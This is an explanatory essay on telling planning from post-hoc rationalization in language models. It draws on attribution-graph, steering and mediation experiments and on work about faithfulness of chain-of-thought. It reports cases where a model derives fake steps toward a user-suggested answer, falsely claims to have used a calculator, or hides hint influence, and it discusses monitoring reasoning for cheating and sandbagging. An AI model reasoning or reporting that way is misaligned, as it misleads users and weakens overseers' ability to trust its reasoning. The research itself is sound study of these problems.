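# Telling planning apart from post-hoc rationalization inside a language model

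## Two ways of writing toward a fixed ending

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, from left to right. But it can internally represent the word or number that will end a passage well before writing it. When a model picks a rhyme and then writes a line that leads to it, researchers call this planning. The same ability can produce rationalization, in which the model takes an answer from somewhere other than the problem and writes steps that appear to derive it. Telling the two apart is a problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models. It matters mainly because people read a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer.

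Both patterns turned up in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave it the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break, before the second line began, and it helped to select the words in between. In another test the prompt asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot compute directly, and the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand as 4. The calculation required multiplying the cosine by 5. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, a figure it had reached by working backwards from 4 and dividing by 5. (The true value is about 0.755.)

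The two cases look much the same inside the model. Each has an *endpoint*, meaning a word, answer or action that the model represents internally before writing it. If that representation causes the model to produce the endpoint later, this is *forward planning*. If it also causes the model to write the words that lead up to the endpoint, this is *backward planning*. Neither definition depends on truth or honesty. Accordingly, a reader who commented on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's public summary of the work, described faked reasoning as a special case of planning ahead. In that reader's account, the model settles on a word in the poem or a number in the arithmetic, then finds the sentence or steps that lead to it.

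The comment seems right about the mechanism, or at least neither case contradicts it. But the model chose "rabbit" because the task required a rhyme, while it took 4 on a user's word. The model also uses 0.8 to justify 4, whereas nobody reads "His hunger was like a starving" as a justification for "rabbit".

This matters to anyone who uses reasoning text as evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, an organization that evaluates new models for dangerous capabilities, had an AI system review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. The system found many cases of cheating, and its review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. An open description of cheating is informative even if models often leave things out, but the absence of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence, since a rationalizing model could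 write reasoning that looks equally innocent. METR also asked OpenAI a checklist of questions, partly to gain confidence that the monitoring results were not misleading.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends, roughly, keeping written reasoning for its value in communication but not treating it as a sufficient explanation without further checks. Skepticism about written reasoning can also go too far. A 2024 forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, grants that models' written reasoning does not always show how they solved a problem, but objects to the general skepticism people base on this.

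### How a model produces text, and how researchers look inside

A *token* is the unit that a model reads and writes, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku reads the French word "contraire" as more than one token. To generate text, the model takes in all the tokens so far, outputs one more, appends it and repeats. When it writes "His", the word "rabbit" is not yet in the text, so any link between the two words must come from the numbers inside the model.

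Those numbers pass through a stack of *layers*, or successive rounds of computation. Some layers move information between tokens, for example from "Dallas" to the end of a question about Dallas, and others process it in place. The *residual stream* is the list of numbers (a vector) at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. If a prompt ends in "Let's think step by step:", the residual stream at the colon holds whatever the model has computed about the question before it writes any reasoning. Researchers call the values at any point in this computation *activations*. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that represents something recognizable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

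*Chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible might first write which sport the athlete plays and then answer yes or no. The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that this text is ordinary. In the format of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, one marker opens the analysis and another opens the final answer, and the model generates the same kind of text after both.

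To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from them. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict from the activations at that colon whether the model will eventually answer yes or no. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene on the activations to test whether the model uses it.

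*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. When Cox and colleagues steered a model toward "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, it changed its correct "no" to "yes" and wrote in support that Messi is a basketball player. *Patching* means replacing an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run. Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this with features. They asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed its Texas features, and put in California features found with a parallel prompt about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

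An *attribution graph* maps which features influenced which others in producing one token. For the Dallas prompt, the main path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin", though the graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues compute these graphs on a more readable substitute that only approximates the original model, so they treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

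### Faithfulness, post-hoc reasoning, motivated reasoning, rationalization

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the reasoning text reflects what actually produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words that mattered to its output, but in fact highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system because the odd highlights would lead them to distrust the wrong outputs, but the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's decision process. In their more worrying example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and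 takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies the computation and will differ from it somewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their definition of faithfulness and this graded view of it.

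They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) reran models many times from each step of a solution and recorded how often the run ended in the original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps were worded almost alike, and both were proposals to look for an error. The first left the probability of the final answer where it was, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. AI judges that saw only the text could beat a simple baseline at identifying the steps that mattered, but they fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. The importance of a step is narrower than faithfulness, and most of these problems were mathematical, but the result still makes it hard to trust an impression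 that a passage looks like real reasoning.

*Post-hoc reasoning* is reasoning text that a model writes after its answer is already fixed, whether or not the text misleads anyone. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, concluded only that there is no strong reason to expect such reasoning to be faithful, since it does not change the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling the reasoning false. Cox and colleagues describe a case where post-hoc reasoning may even be the better behavior. If a capable model gets a question too easy to need working, along with a scratchpad that contains a mistake, it can follow the mistake to a wrong answer or ignore the scratchpad and answer correctly. Most users would presumably want the correct answer, even though it does not depend on the written reasoning.

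Teachers often reason post hoc, as when they work through a sum on the board already knowing the answer. The class correctly takes the steps as a demonstration that the answer is right. The teacher would mislead them only if she claimed to have found the answer that way. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists teaching as a purpose of explanation, separate from justification and persuasion. Readers can easily take chains of thought as demonstrations too, and Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) compares them to what a tutor might say to a student.

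Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, put a model in nearly the teacher's position. They gave it a question and a finished response and asked for the reasoning in between, to use as training material for other models. Everyone involved knows where the answer came from, but the traces can still harm a student model trained on them. The student picks up a confident, linear style that suits a writer who can already see the answer, which the student won't be able to do. To measure the answer's influence, Peng and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made the answer's words rarer in the trace but widened the gap in uncertainty, which means that the answer was influencing the text more,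 in a way that was harder to see.

*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered toward a conclusion by something other than the evidence, such as a trained preference or a *hint*. A hint is a cue added to a question that points to one answer without being evidence from the problem itself. A typical hint is "An expert indicates the answer is A." In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) count a response as motivated when the model chooses the hinted option but chooses a different one without the hint.

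Lindsey and colleagues distinguish motivated reasoning from bullshitting, a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. When nobody suggested an answer to the cosine problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The model appears to have guessed. Its account was false, but there is no evidence that a number chosen in advance shaped it.

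*Rationalization* is text that presents its steps as the reasons for an answer that something else determined. The term comes from the study of people. *Motivated explanation*, an article on human reasoning, reviews evidence that most moral judgments are quick and intuitive, and that the justifications people give for them usually do not reflect their actual basis. People often keep a judgment even after seeing all their reasons for it fail. Psychologists also tend to attribute rationalization to a motive, and *When Rituals Fail* traces that idea from the psychoanalytic defense of the ego to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Applied to a language model, the term need only describe a mismatch between the reasons in the text and the cause of the answer. It leaves open whether anything in the model resembles a motive.

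Suppose the same teacher has to award an essay prize. If the result is still open and she reads a favorite's entry generously because she hopes it will win, her reasoning is motivated but not post hoc. If the head teacher has already told her who will win, and she attributes the win to the essay's clear structure in her report, she is rationalizing. If she states in her report that the head teacher chose the winner, and then praises the structure, her reasoning is post hoc but her account is faithful.

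Published definitions often do not distinguish between these two ways of writing. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful reasoning, defines post-hoc reasoning as steps that a model constructs afterwards "to rationalize a predetermined answer", so all post-hoc reasoning is unfaithful by definition. Mirtaheri and Belkin likewise describe motivated reasoning as rationalizing a predetermined answer.

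Experimental evidence supports keeping them apart. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted misleading cues in questions and tracked the probability of the model's final answer after each step of its reasoning. In some small models that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, the probability of the cued answer climbed as the reasoning went on, though the text never acknowledged the cue. The reasoning helped produce the answer but was unfaithful about where the answer came from. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, showed the reverse pattern. When its text acknowledged the cue, the probability was high from the start and hardly moved.

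*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar split across questions. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when the model's initial belief was weak, while answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning occurred mostly when the belief was strong. If this pattern holds generally, unchanged answers are a poor measure of how often explanations are unfaithful, though researchers often take them as a sign that the reasoning is post hoc.

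## What would separate planning from rationalization

If a planned rhyme and a rationalized answer can run on the same internal machinery, an experimenter has to find measurements that would come out differently in the two cases. It helps to draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it can directly influence. Five variables are enough:

- Q is the question or task.
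- C is an irrelevant cue, such as a hint.
- E is the endpoint, as the model represents it just before it starts writing the steps.
- S is the written steps.
- A is the final answer.

The arrows follow the order of events. Q and C can influence E, those three can influence S, and all four can influence A. C has direct arrows to S and A because the hint stays in the prompt, where the model can read it again at every token. E can be empty, since a model that actually works out a long sum may have no answer when it starts.

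Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used a simpler diagram with only the instruction, the steps and the answer, and classified models by which arrows the experiments supported. If the instruction affects the answer only through the steps, they call the structure a causal chain and interpret the model as reasoning. If the instruction produces both the steps and the answer, but the steps don't affect the answer, they call it a common cause and interpret the model as explaining a belief it already has. GPT-3.5 Turbo fit the common-cause pattern on long additions, where random digits in its working barely changed its accuracy. *Correlation or Causation* (2025), which uses the same scheme, concludes that a real model is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

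Neither diagram represents the belief separately. A teacher who already knows the answer while working through a sum on the board and a model that took its answer from a hint would both count as cases of a common cause. With C and E in the diagram, an experimenter can study where the belief came from separately from what it did.

### Four effects

In the formulas below, do(C = 1) means that the experimenter sets C to 1, here by adding the hint. P(A = a | do(C = 1)) is the probability that the model then answers a. Q stays the same throughout.

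The *source effect* is how much the cue changes the answer:

P(A = a | do(C = 1)) − P(A = a | do(C = 0))

Here a is the answer the cue points to. If a model answers 4 equally often with and without the user's remark, the remark did not cause that answer. Some other irrelevant factor might still have caused it, because the test covers only the cue the experimenter varied.

The *shaping effect* is how much the steps change when the experimenter swaps one endpoint for another and leaves the prompt alone:

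D[P(S | do(E = e′)), P(S | do(E = e))]

D stands for any measure of the distance between two distributions of text. In the cosine problem, a simple choice would be the difference in how often the model writes a particular value for the cosine. If the model works backward from its endpoint, changing the endpoint from 4 to 3 should make it write 0.6 instead of 0.8. Backward planning means a shaping effect above zero.

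The *revision effect* is how much the answer changes when the experimenter replaces the steps and keeps the prompt and the endpoint the same:

P(A = a | do(S = s′)) − P(A = a | do(S = s))

Post-hoc reasoning should give a revision effect near zero, but an effect near zero does not reliably show that the reasoning was post hoc. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026, updated from the 2025 position paper), Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that models often have redundant routes to the same answer. If an experimenter blocks one route, another can take over, so a step that the model did use may look unused.

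The *bypass effect* is how much the answer changes when the experimenter swaps the endpoint but holds the steps fixed:

P(A = a | do(E = e′, S = s)) − P(A = a | do(E = e, S = s))

This time, *a* is the answer that the new endpoint e′ points to. The swap has to last until the model answers, or the model could recompute the old endpoint from the prompt.

The size of the bypass effect depends on which steps the experimenter holds fixed. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives a similar example from medicine. A patient takes aspirin only when receiving a certain drug, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. The drug therefore has a direct effect if aspirin is held at a normal dose, but none if it is held at zero. In the same way, the endpoint has little influence on the result when the steps end in "so the total is 30", but it may determine the result entirely when they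 trail off between two options. A single bypass figure is therefore hard to interpret without the steps that produced it.

Some researchers already train models on quantities close to these. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a training method that weakened the answer's direct dependence on the prompt and strengthened its dependence on the reasoning text. These changes correspond roughly to a smaller bypass and a larger revision effect, but neither guarantees that the reasoning text is free of the cue's influence.

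### What the text claims

None of the four effects covers what the text claims about how the model reached the answer. Suppose a model takes 4 from the user and divides by 5. It could write "You got 4, so the cosine would have to be 0.8" or "The cosine is 0.8, so the result is 4". The source of the 4 and the arithmetic are the same in both, but only the second version falsely presents the 4 as a result.

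Philosophers include this comparison between causes and stated reasons in their definitions of rationalization, as in the blog post *a theory of rationalization* (2015). In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) also require a distorting factor, something that makes a person favor a conclusion without being good evidence for it. The factor must bias the person's search for reasons and go unmentioned in the reasons they give. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it, and soon recalls that some of the papers he sold her last week were wet. Schwitzgebel and Ellis think post-hoc reasoning is often perfectly acceptable when there is no distorting factor.

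So it seems that nobody can tell planning from rationalization by looking at the mechanism alone. The two versions of the cosine answer support this view. It is also supported by the fact that whether a cue distorts reasoning depends on whether it is good evidence, which is partly a fact about the world. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine someone reading an ice cream lobby's study, which claims that ice cream adds three years to life. The reader assumes the study is flawed and looks for the flaw. This is a biased search for a conclusion chosen in advance, but the bias is reasonable. Similarly, a model might defer to "a professor thinks the answer is B" through identical circuits whether professors are usually right or usually wrong about such questions.

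There are three good replies to this. First, the model's internal computation produces the text, so a model that mentions the hint must differ internally from one that leaves it out, and a complete account of the mechanism would include that difference. Second, some of what matters is invisible in the text. Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies from rationalization because a person who rationalizes must at least weakly accept the reasons they give. If a language model has anything like this acceptance, it would have to be internal. Third, reading the text alone provides limited evidence. *FaithCoT-Bench* treats the model's internal reasoning path as unobservable, and its labels rest on experts' judgments of signs in the text, such as skipped steps.

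The replies show that the mechanism is necessary and that, in principle, it contains the causes of every word in the text. But someone still has to interpret the words and judge whether the cue was evidence. Measuring the four effects does neither, so the narrower version of the view holds: two cases can match on all four effects and still differ in whether they are rationalizations.

### An invented example

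The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers a multiple-choice question 100 times in each of three conditions. The hint favors option B.

| Prompt | Steps | Runs that end in B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 20 |
| With the hint | Written with the hint | 80 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 50 |

The source effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. In the last condition, the experimenter puts the hint in the prompt but pastes in steps from runs without it. The hint cannot have influenced those steps, so the rise from 0.20 to 0.50 must be an effect of the hint that bypasses the text. The remaining rise, from 0.50 to 0.80, comes from replacing the unhinted steps with hinted ones while keeping the hint in the prompt, so that part of the effect goes through the text.

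To write this as a formula, let p(c, k) be the probability of B when the prompt has cue c and the steps come from a prompt with cue k. Then:

p(1,1) − p(0,0) = [p(1,0) − p(0,0)] + [p(1,1) − p(1,0)] = 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60

Mediation analysis splits an effect in this way. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied it to language models, treating the reasoning steps as the mediator between question and answer. The part of the effect that doesn't pass through the text, 0.30, resembles the bypass effect but is broader. It includes any influence the hint has on the answer outside the steps, whether the model forms an endpoint early or rereads the hint at the end.

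This analysis is easier to do on language models than on patients. To measure the drug's direct effect in Pearl's sense, a doctor would need to know how much aspirin each treated patient would have taken without the drug, which means observing the same person with and without it. An experimenter can run the model under both conditions and paste text from one run into the other. The main worry is that a model may not respond normally to pasted text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that inserted sentences had weaker effects than sentences the model itself produced in context.

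*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) explains that the total can be divided differently when the two routes interact, so the equal split is not the only correct one. To test for an interaction, the experimenter needs a fourth condition, with hinted steps in a prompt that has no hint. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model chooses B in 35 of 100 of these runs. The steps alone then add 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, and the part that bypasses the text becomes 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, so the total is still 0.60. The 0.15 that has moved from the steps to the other part is the interaction, the extra influence that the hint and the hinted steps have together.

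In an extreme case, a treatment's entire effect comes from the interaction between its direct and indirect paths. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease jointly with it. Neither works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works. A hint could behave like this if it led the model to write steps that left B and D tied, and the hint then broke the tie.

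This matters when comparing published figures. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measure the effect through the text by placing hinted steps in an unhinted prompt, so their formula would give 0.15 here, not 0.30. Macar and colleagues also move hinted steps into an unhinted prompt, a few sentences at a time. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reuses their test on the grounds that, with no cue in the prompt, any remaining shift must come through the text.

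### Why an effect through the text does not clear the model

The 0.30 through the text is suspect as well as the 0.30 past it, because a language model writes its own steps with the hint in view. Under US employment law, as Pearl explains, a discrimination case depends on whether an applicant's sex directly influenced the hiring decision, not on whether it influenced the applicant's qualifications. This division works because the employer did not create the qualifications. A language model is more like an employer who also writes the applicants' résumés, and who could follow them scrupulously and still discriminate.

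Barez and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The correct answer is 30 cm, but the prompt includes a false line saying that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model may copy that line into its last step as if it were a calculation, without mentioning the source, and answer 32. The false line then affects the answer through the written step. The answer follows from that step, which would probably produce 32 even in a prompt without the false line.

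Steps biased by a hint can be much harder to spot than that. In the multiple-choice example, the model might check both B and D without the hint, but only B with it. Every sentence it writes with the hint could be true and relevant, and the hint's influence would show only in what the model left out. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and reconsider.

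Zaman and Srivastava draw a more favorable conclusion from such effects. They argue that if hinted steps change the answer even when they never mention the hint, the steps were not purely post hoc. That is right, and it answers a common criticism of written reasoning, but it leaves open whether the steps were a fair treatment of the question.

A test from Schwitzgebel and Ellis comes closer to that. They ask whether the person would have found the same reasons sufficient without the preference. The fourth condition is roughly equivalent, since it shows the steps produced with the hint to a model that hasn't seen the hint. The steps persuaded that model in only 35 of 100 runs. Passing the test would not rule out rationalization, though, because one-sided steps can persuade a reader who never sees the other side. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat their test as a diagnostic rather than a definition,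 partly because even a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds reasons that would satisfy anyone.

### Predictions for four cases

The table below applies the four effects, and the question of what the text claims, to four cases. The entries are predictions from the definitions, not results. In the first three cases, C can be any irrelevant remark that favors a different outcome. In the proof case, A is the verdict that the proof is complete, because the theorem is known from the start.

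| Case | Source effect | Shaping effect | Revision effect | Bypass effect | What the text claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned rhyme | Near zero | Large | Large if the new words no longer suit the planned ending | Small if the words leave one natural ending | Nothing about how the model chose the word |
| Recalled answer, honestly explained | Near zero | Large | Small | Large | That the model remembered the answer and the steps support it (true) |
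| Proof sought backward from a known theorem | Near zero | Large | Large if the model checks the proof | Small if the model checks the proof | That the steps prove the theorem (true if the proof is valid) |
| Hinted answer passed off as derived | Large | Large if the model settles on the answer before writing | Small if the hint acts past the text, larger if it acts through the steps | Large if the hint acts through an early endpoint and past the text | That the steps are where the answer came from (false) |

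The shaping effect can be large in every row, so evidence that a model worked backward from its ending does not show that it rationalized. Mathematicians often work backward from the result they want, and doing so does not make a valid proof less valid.

The revision and bypass effects could even be misleading. When a model recalls an answer and explains it honestly, the steps have little effect and the endpoint mostly determines the answer, which is the pattern people associate with rationalization. An answer produced by a hint that distorts the steps could look better on both measures. An investigator who relied on them would then flag the model with the honest explanation and pass the other one.

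The source effect separates the hinted answer from the rest, as long as the experimenter varies the right cue. But the effect would be just as large if the model wrote "I am going with B because the professor suggested it". That disclosure changes the last column and could leave the others unchanged.

Schwitzgebel (2007) argues in *What is "Rationalization"?* that a valid argument does not rule out rationalization, because a person can rationalize with perfectly sound reasons if the wrong things drive the reasoning. The proof's validity therefore shows that the theorem is true, but it would not support a claim about how the model came to believe the theorem. Most written proofs make no such claim. If the model added "I had no idea whether this was true until the last line", the proof would still be valid, but that account of how the model came to believe the theorem would be false.

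### Are motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness independent?

Howe and Carroll (2025) argue in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness are "orthogonal", meaning that either can occur without the other. A model's written reasoning would be faithful but motivated if it accurately recorded a process biased toward a conclusion chosen in advance. It would be unfaithful but not motivated if it gave a careful argument unrelated to the model's actual computation.

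Reasoning can be motivated without being unfaithful, and unfaithful without being motivated. The table has no such mixed cases, since the hinted answer is both, the recalled answer and the proof are neither, and the rhyme doesn't offer reasons, but small changes to its rows produce them. If the model recalls an answer and claims to have calculated it, the text is unfaithful although nothing irrelevant pulled the model toward that answer. Barez and colleagues recount a similar real case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 36 + 59 partly with a kind of internal lookup table but, when asked about its method, described carrying digits in the usual way. For the opposite case, suppose the model with the hint writes "The professor prefers B, so I looked for points in its favor". This reasoning is motivated, but the text describes it accurately.

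Howe and Carroll's own version of the faithful but motivated case is harder to accept. In their version, a model sincerely follows its distorted reasoning and writes it down as it goes, without necessarily mentioning what distorted it. Whether this counts as faithful depends on how much a faithful text must disclose. Barez and colleagues require *completeness*, which means disclosing every critical cause of the conclusion, though not every internal computation. By this definition, a text that leaves out the preference that steered the reasoning is unfaithful, even if it records each step accurately.

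Zaman and Srivastava would disagree with that conclusion. They argue that turning a model's distributed computation into a linear account always loses something, and that a text that leaves out a hint may be merely incomplete. This seems a fair warning against treating every omission as deceptive, but it is less convincing when the omitted cause is large. In the invented example, the hint raises the share of B answers from 20% to 80%, so an explanation of B that leaves out the hint is missing a major cause of the answer.

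The independence argument holds conceptually, as long as faithfulness means only that the text matches the steps the model actually went through. The two problems may still be related in practice, because a model with a reason to favor one answer may also tend to omit that reason from its text. Only data could show how often this happens.

The argument also exposes a gap in the diagram. Howe and Carroll are mainly concerned with preferences that a model acquires in training, which an experimenter cannot delete from the prompt. To measure a source effect for a trained preference, C would have to stand for the training itself, and the experimenter would have to compare the model with an otherwise identical one that never received that training.

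## How a planned ending shapes the words before it

The effect of a planned ending on earlier words is easiest to see in rhyming verse, because a rhyme constrains only the end of a line. A model writing the second line of a couplet could improvise, choosing each word to fit the words so far and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could pick candidate rhymes first and write a line that leads to one of them.

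### "Rabbit", "habit" and "green"

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph for the carrot couplet traces "rabbit" back to the line break. Features on the word "it" activate features for the rhyming sound, which activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model writes "His". These candidates then help determine the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected improvisation, in which features for the sound of "grab it" and features for the meaning of the line would combine at the last word to favor "rabbit".

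To test this in the original model, the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this change at one token after another, and it affected the last word only at the line break. The ending therefore depended on something the model had computed before the second line began, which is evidence of forward planning.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines backward planning through the model's choice of the word "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break promote features that are usually active just before a comparison, and "like a" lets the line end with an animal. When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model switched to the other candidate, "habit", and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison.

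They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, the model had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light". The prompt stayed the same while the ending and the words before it changed, so this measures the shaping effect fairly directly.

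Some of the new lines don't fit their endings well. For example, a poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line leads up to "green". The 70% figure is therefore a better measure of forward planning than of backward planning. One of the published "rabbit" lines ends in "hare", which suggests that the injected feature represents the animal as well as the word.

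Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan.

### Two conditions

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, generalized the couplet example into a test for planning. (Ameisen was also one of Lindsey's coauthors.) They count something as planning only when the same representation does both forward and backward planning, and they tighten both conditions. Forward planning requires at least one other token before the planned word, and backward planning requires that the representation cause the model to write a context that "licenses" the word, meaning one in which it fits.

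A model could meet the condition for forward planning without the planned word shaping the words before it. While processing "The capital of Texas", it might already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But it would write "is" in between with or without that representation, so "Austin" would not have shaped that word.

Decoding a future word with a probe doesn't establish either condition, because both are about causes. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, even though the task requires no planning.

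### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen began with planning just one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They assembled 458 such descriptions, 105 of which required "an", and tested five models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

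All five models did well on "a", the more common article. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The failures do not seem to come from not knowing the answer, because in a similar task about counting animals, small models wrote things like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

Inside the models, features for "accountant" were active on the word "is", and they fed into features that promote "an". Three tests examined whether this connection mattered:

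- *Ablation* means setting features to zero. When Hanna and Ameisen ablated the planning features on questions the model had answered correctly, performance fell, but only on questions that required "an".
- Boosting means the reverse. On questions the model had got wrong, they multiplied the planning features by five. Performance on "an" improved sharply, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and performance on "a" hardly changed. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.
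- In the direct-effect test, they changed the planning features again but froze all the others. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now did harm about as often as it helped.

In the direct-effect test, freezing the other features weakened the effect of the "accountant" direction on "an", which suggests that much of the influence passes through intermediate features that select the article. If boosting "accountant" raised "an" only because their internal directions were similar, freezing the other features would have made little difference.

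Hanna and Ameisen respond to the objection that a model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, with nothing to plan. They point out that the models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", and "is 1 dog left" is a much less plausible unit. The reply is reasonable, although their evidence outside English is mixed. In Spanish, where the article has to match the gender of the noun, few planning features were active and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, swapping the planned noun changed the measure word as expected in up to 52% of cases, but they tested only ten sentences.

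They also forced the wrong article on the models. The best models still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". So a model can sometimes keep its planned ending even when the text before it conflicts with that ending, which matters for any experiment that edits a model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

### Couplets in open models

The same models showed little sign of planning a whole line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and had each of the five models write the next line. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its internal features suggested that, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, it begins the second line with hardly any plan. A few words before the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active. These cause the model to retrieve the sound that ended the first line and choose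 a word that matches it.

To test for planning, researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly high rate given that they don't always rhyme. In the models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, the words in the middle of the second line also changed more than random variation between samples would explain.

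Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the new words led toward the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while they steered it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the changed words had not made it noticeably more likely. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning.

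There were some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the largest model had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", shortly before writing a phrase like "in the night". Steering models with these features in simple children's stories sometimes produced a sensible lead-in to the word, as in "had a recurring dream". But even in the best case, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and had a suitable lead-in.

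Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen family, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Their 1,050 opening lines covered ten rhyme families, such as words in *-ing* and words in *-ight*. To steer from one family to another, they used the difference between average activations:

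steering vector = 1.5 × (average for *-ight* lines − average for *-ing* lines)

They added this vector at a single token near the end of the opening line and let the model write the rest. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", for example, Gemma 2 9B (9B means 9 billion parameters) wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered toward *-ight*. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model produced a correct rhyme without steering.

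To test for backward planning, they took the second line by itself, deleted its last word and had the same model fill the gap. Without the first line, the prompt doesn't show that a rhyme is needed or which one, so any clue has to come from the other words in the second line. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering also gave about as strong a clue to their new rhyme as ordinary lines gave to theirs. This comparison helps address the possibility that the clue comes from the topic alone, since a first line about night could lead to a second line about darkness, which might then suggest "light".

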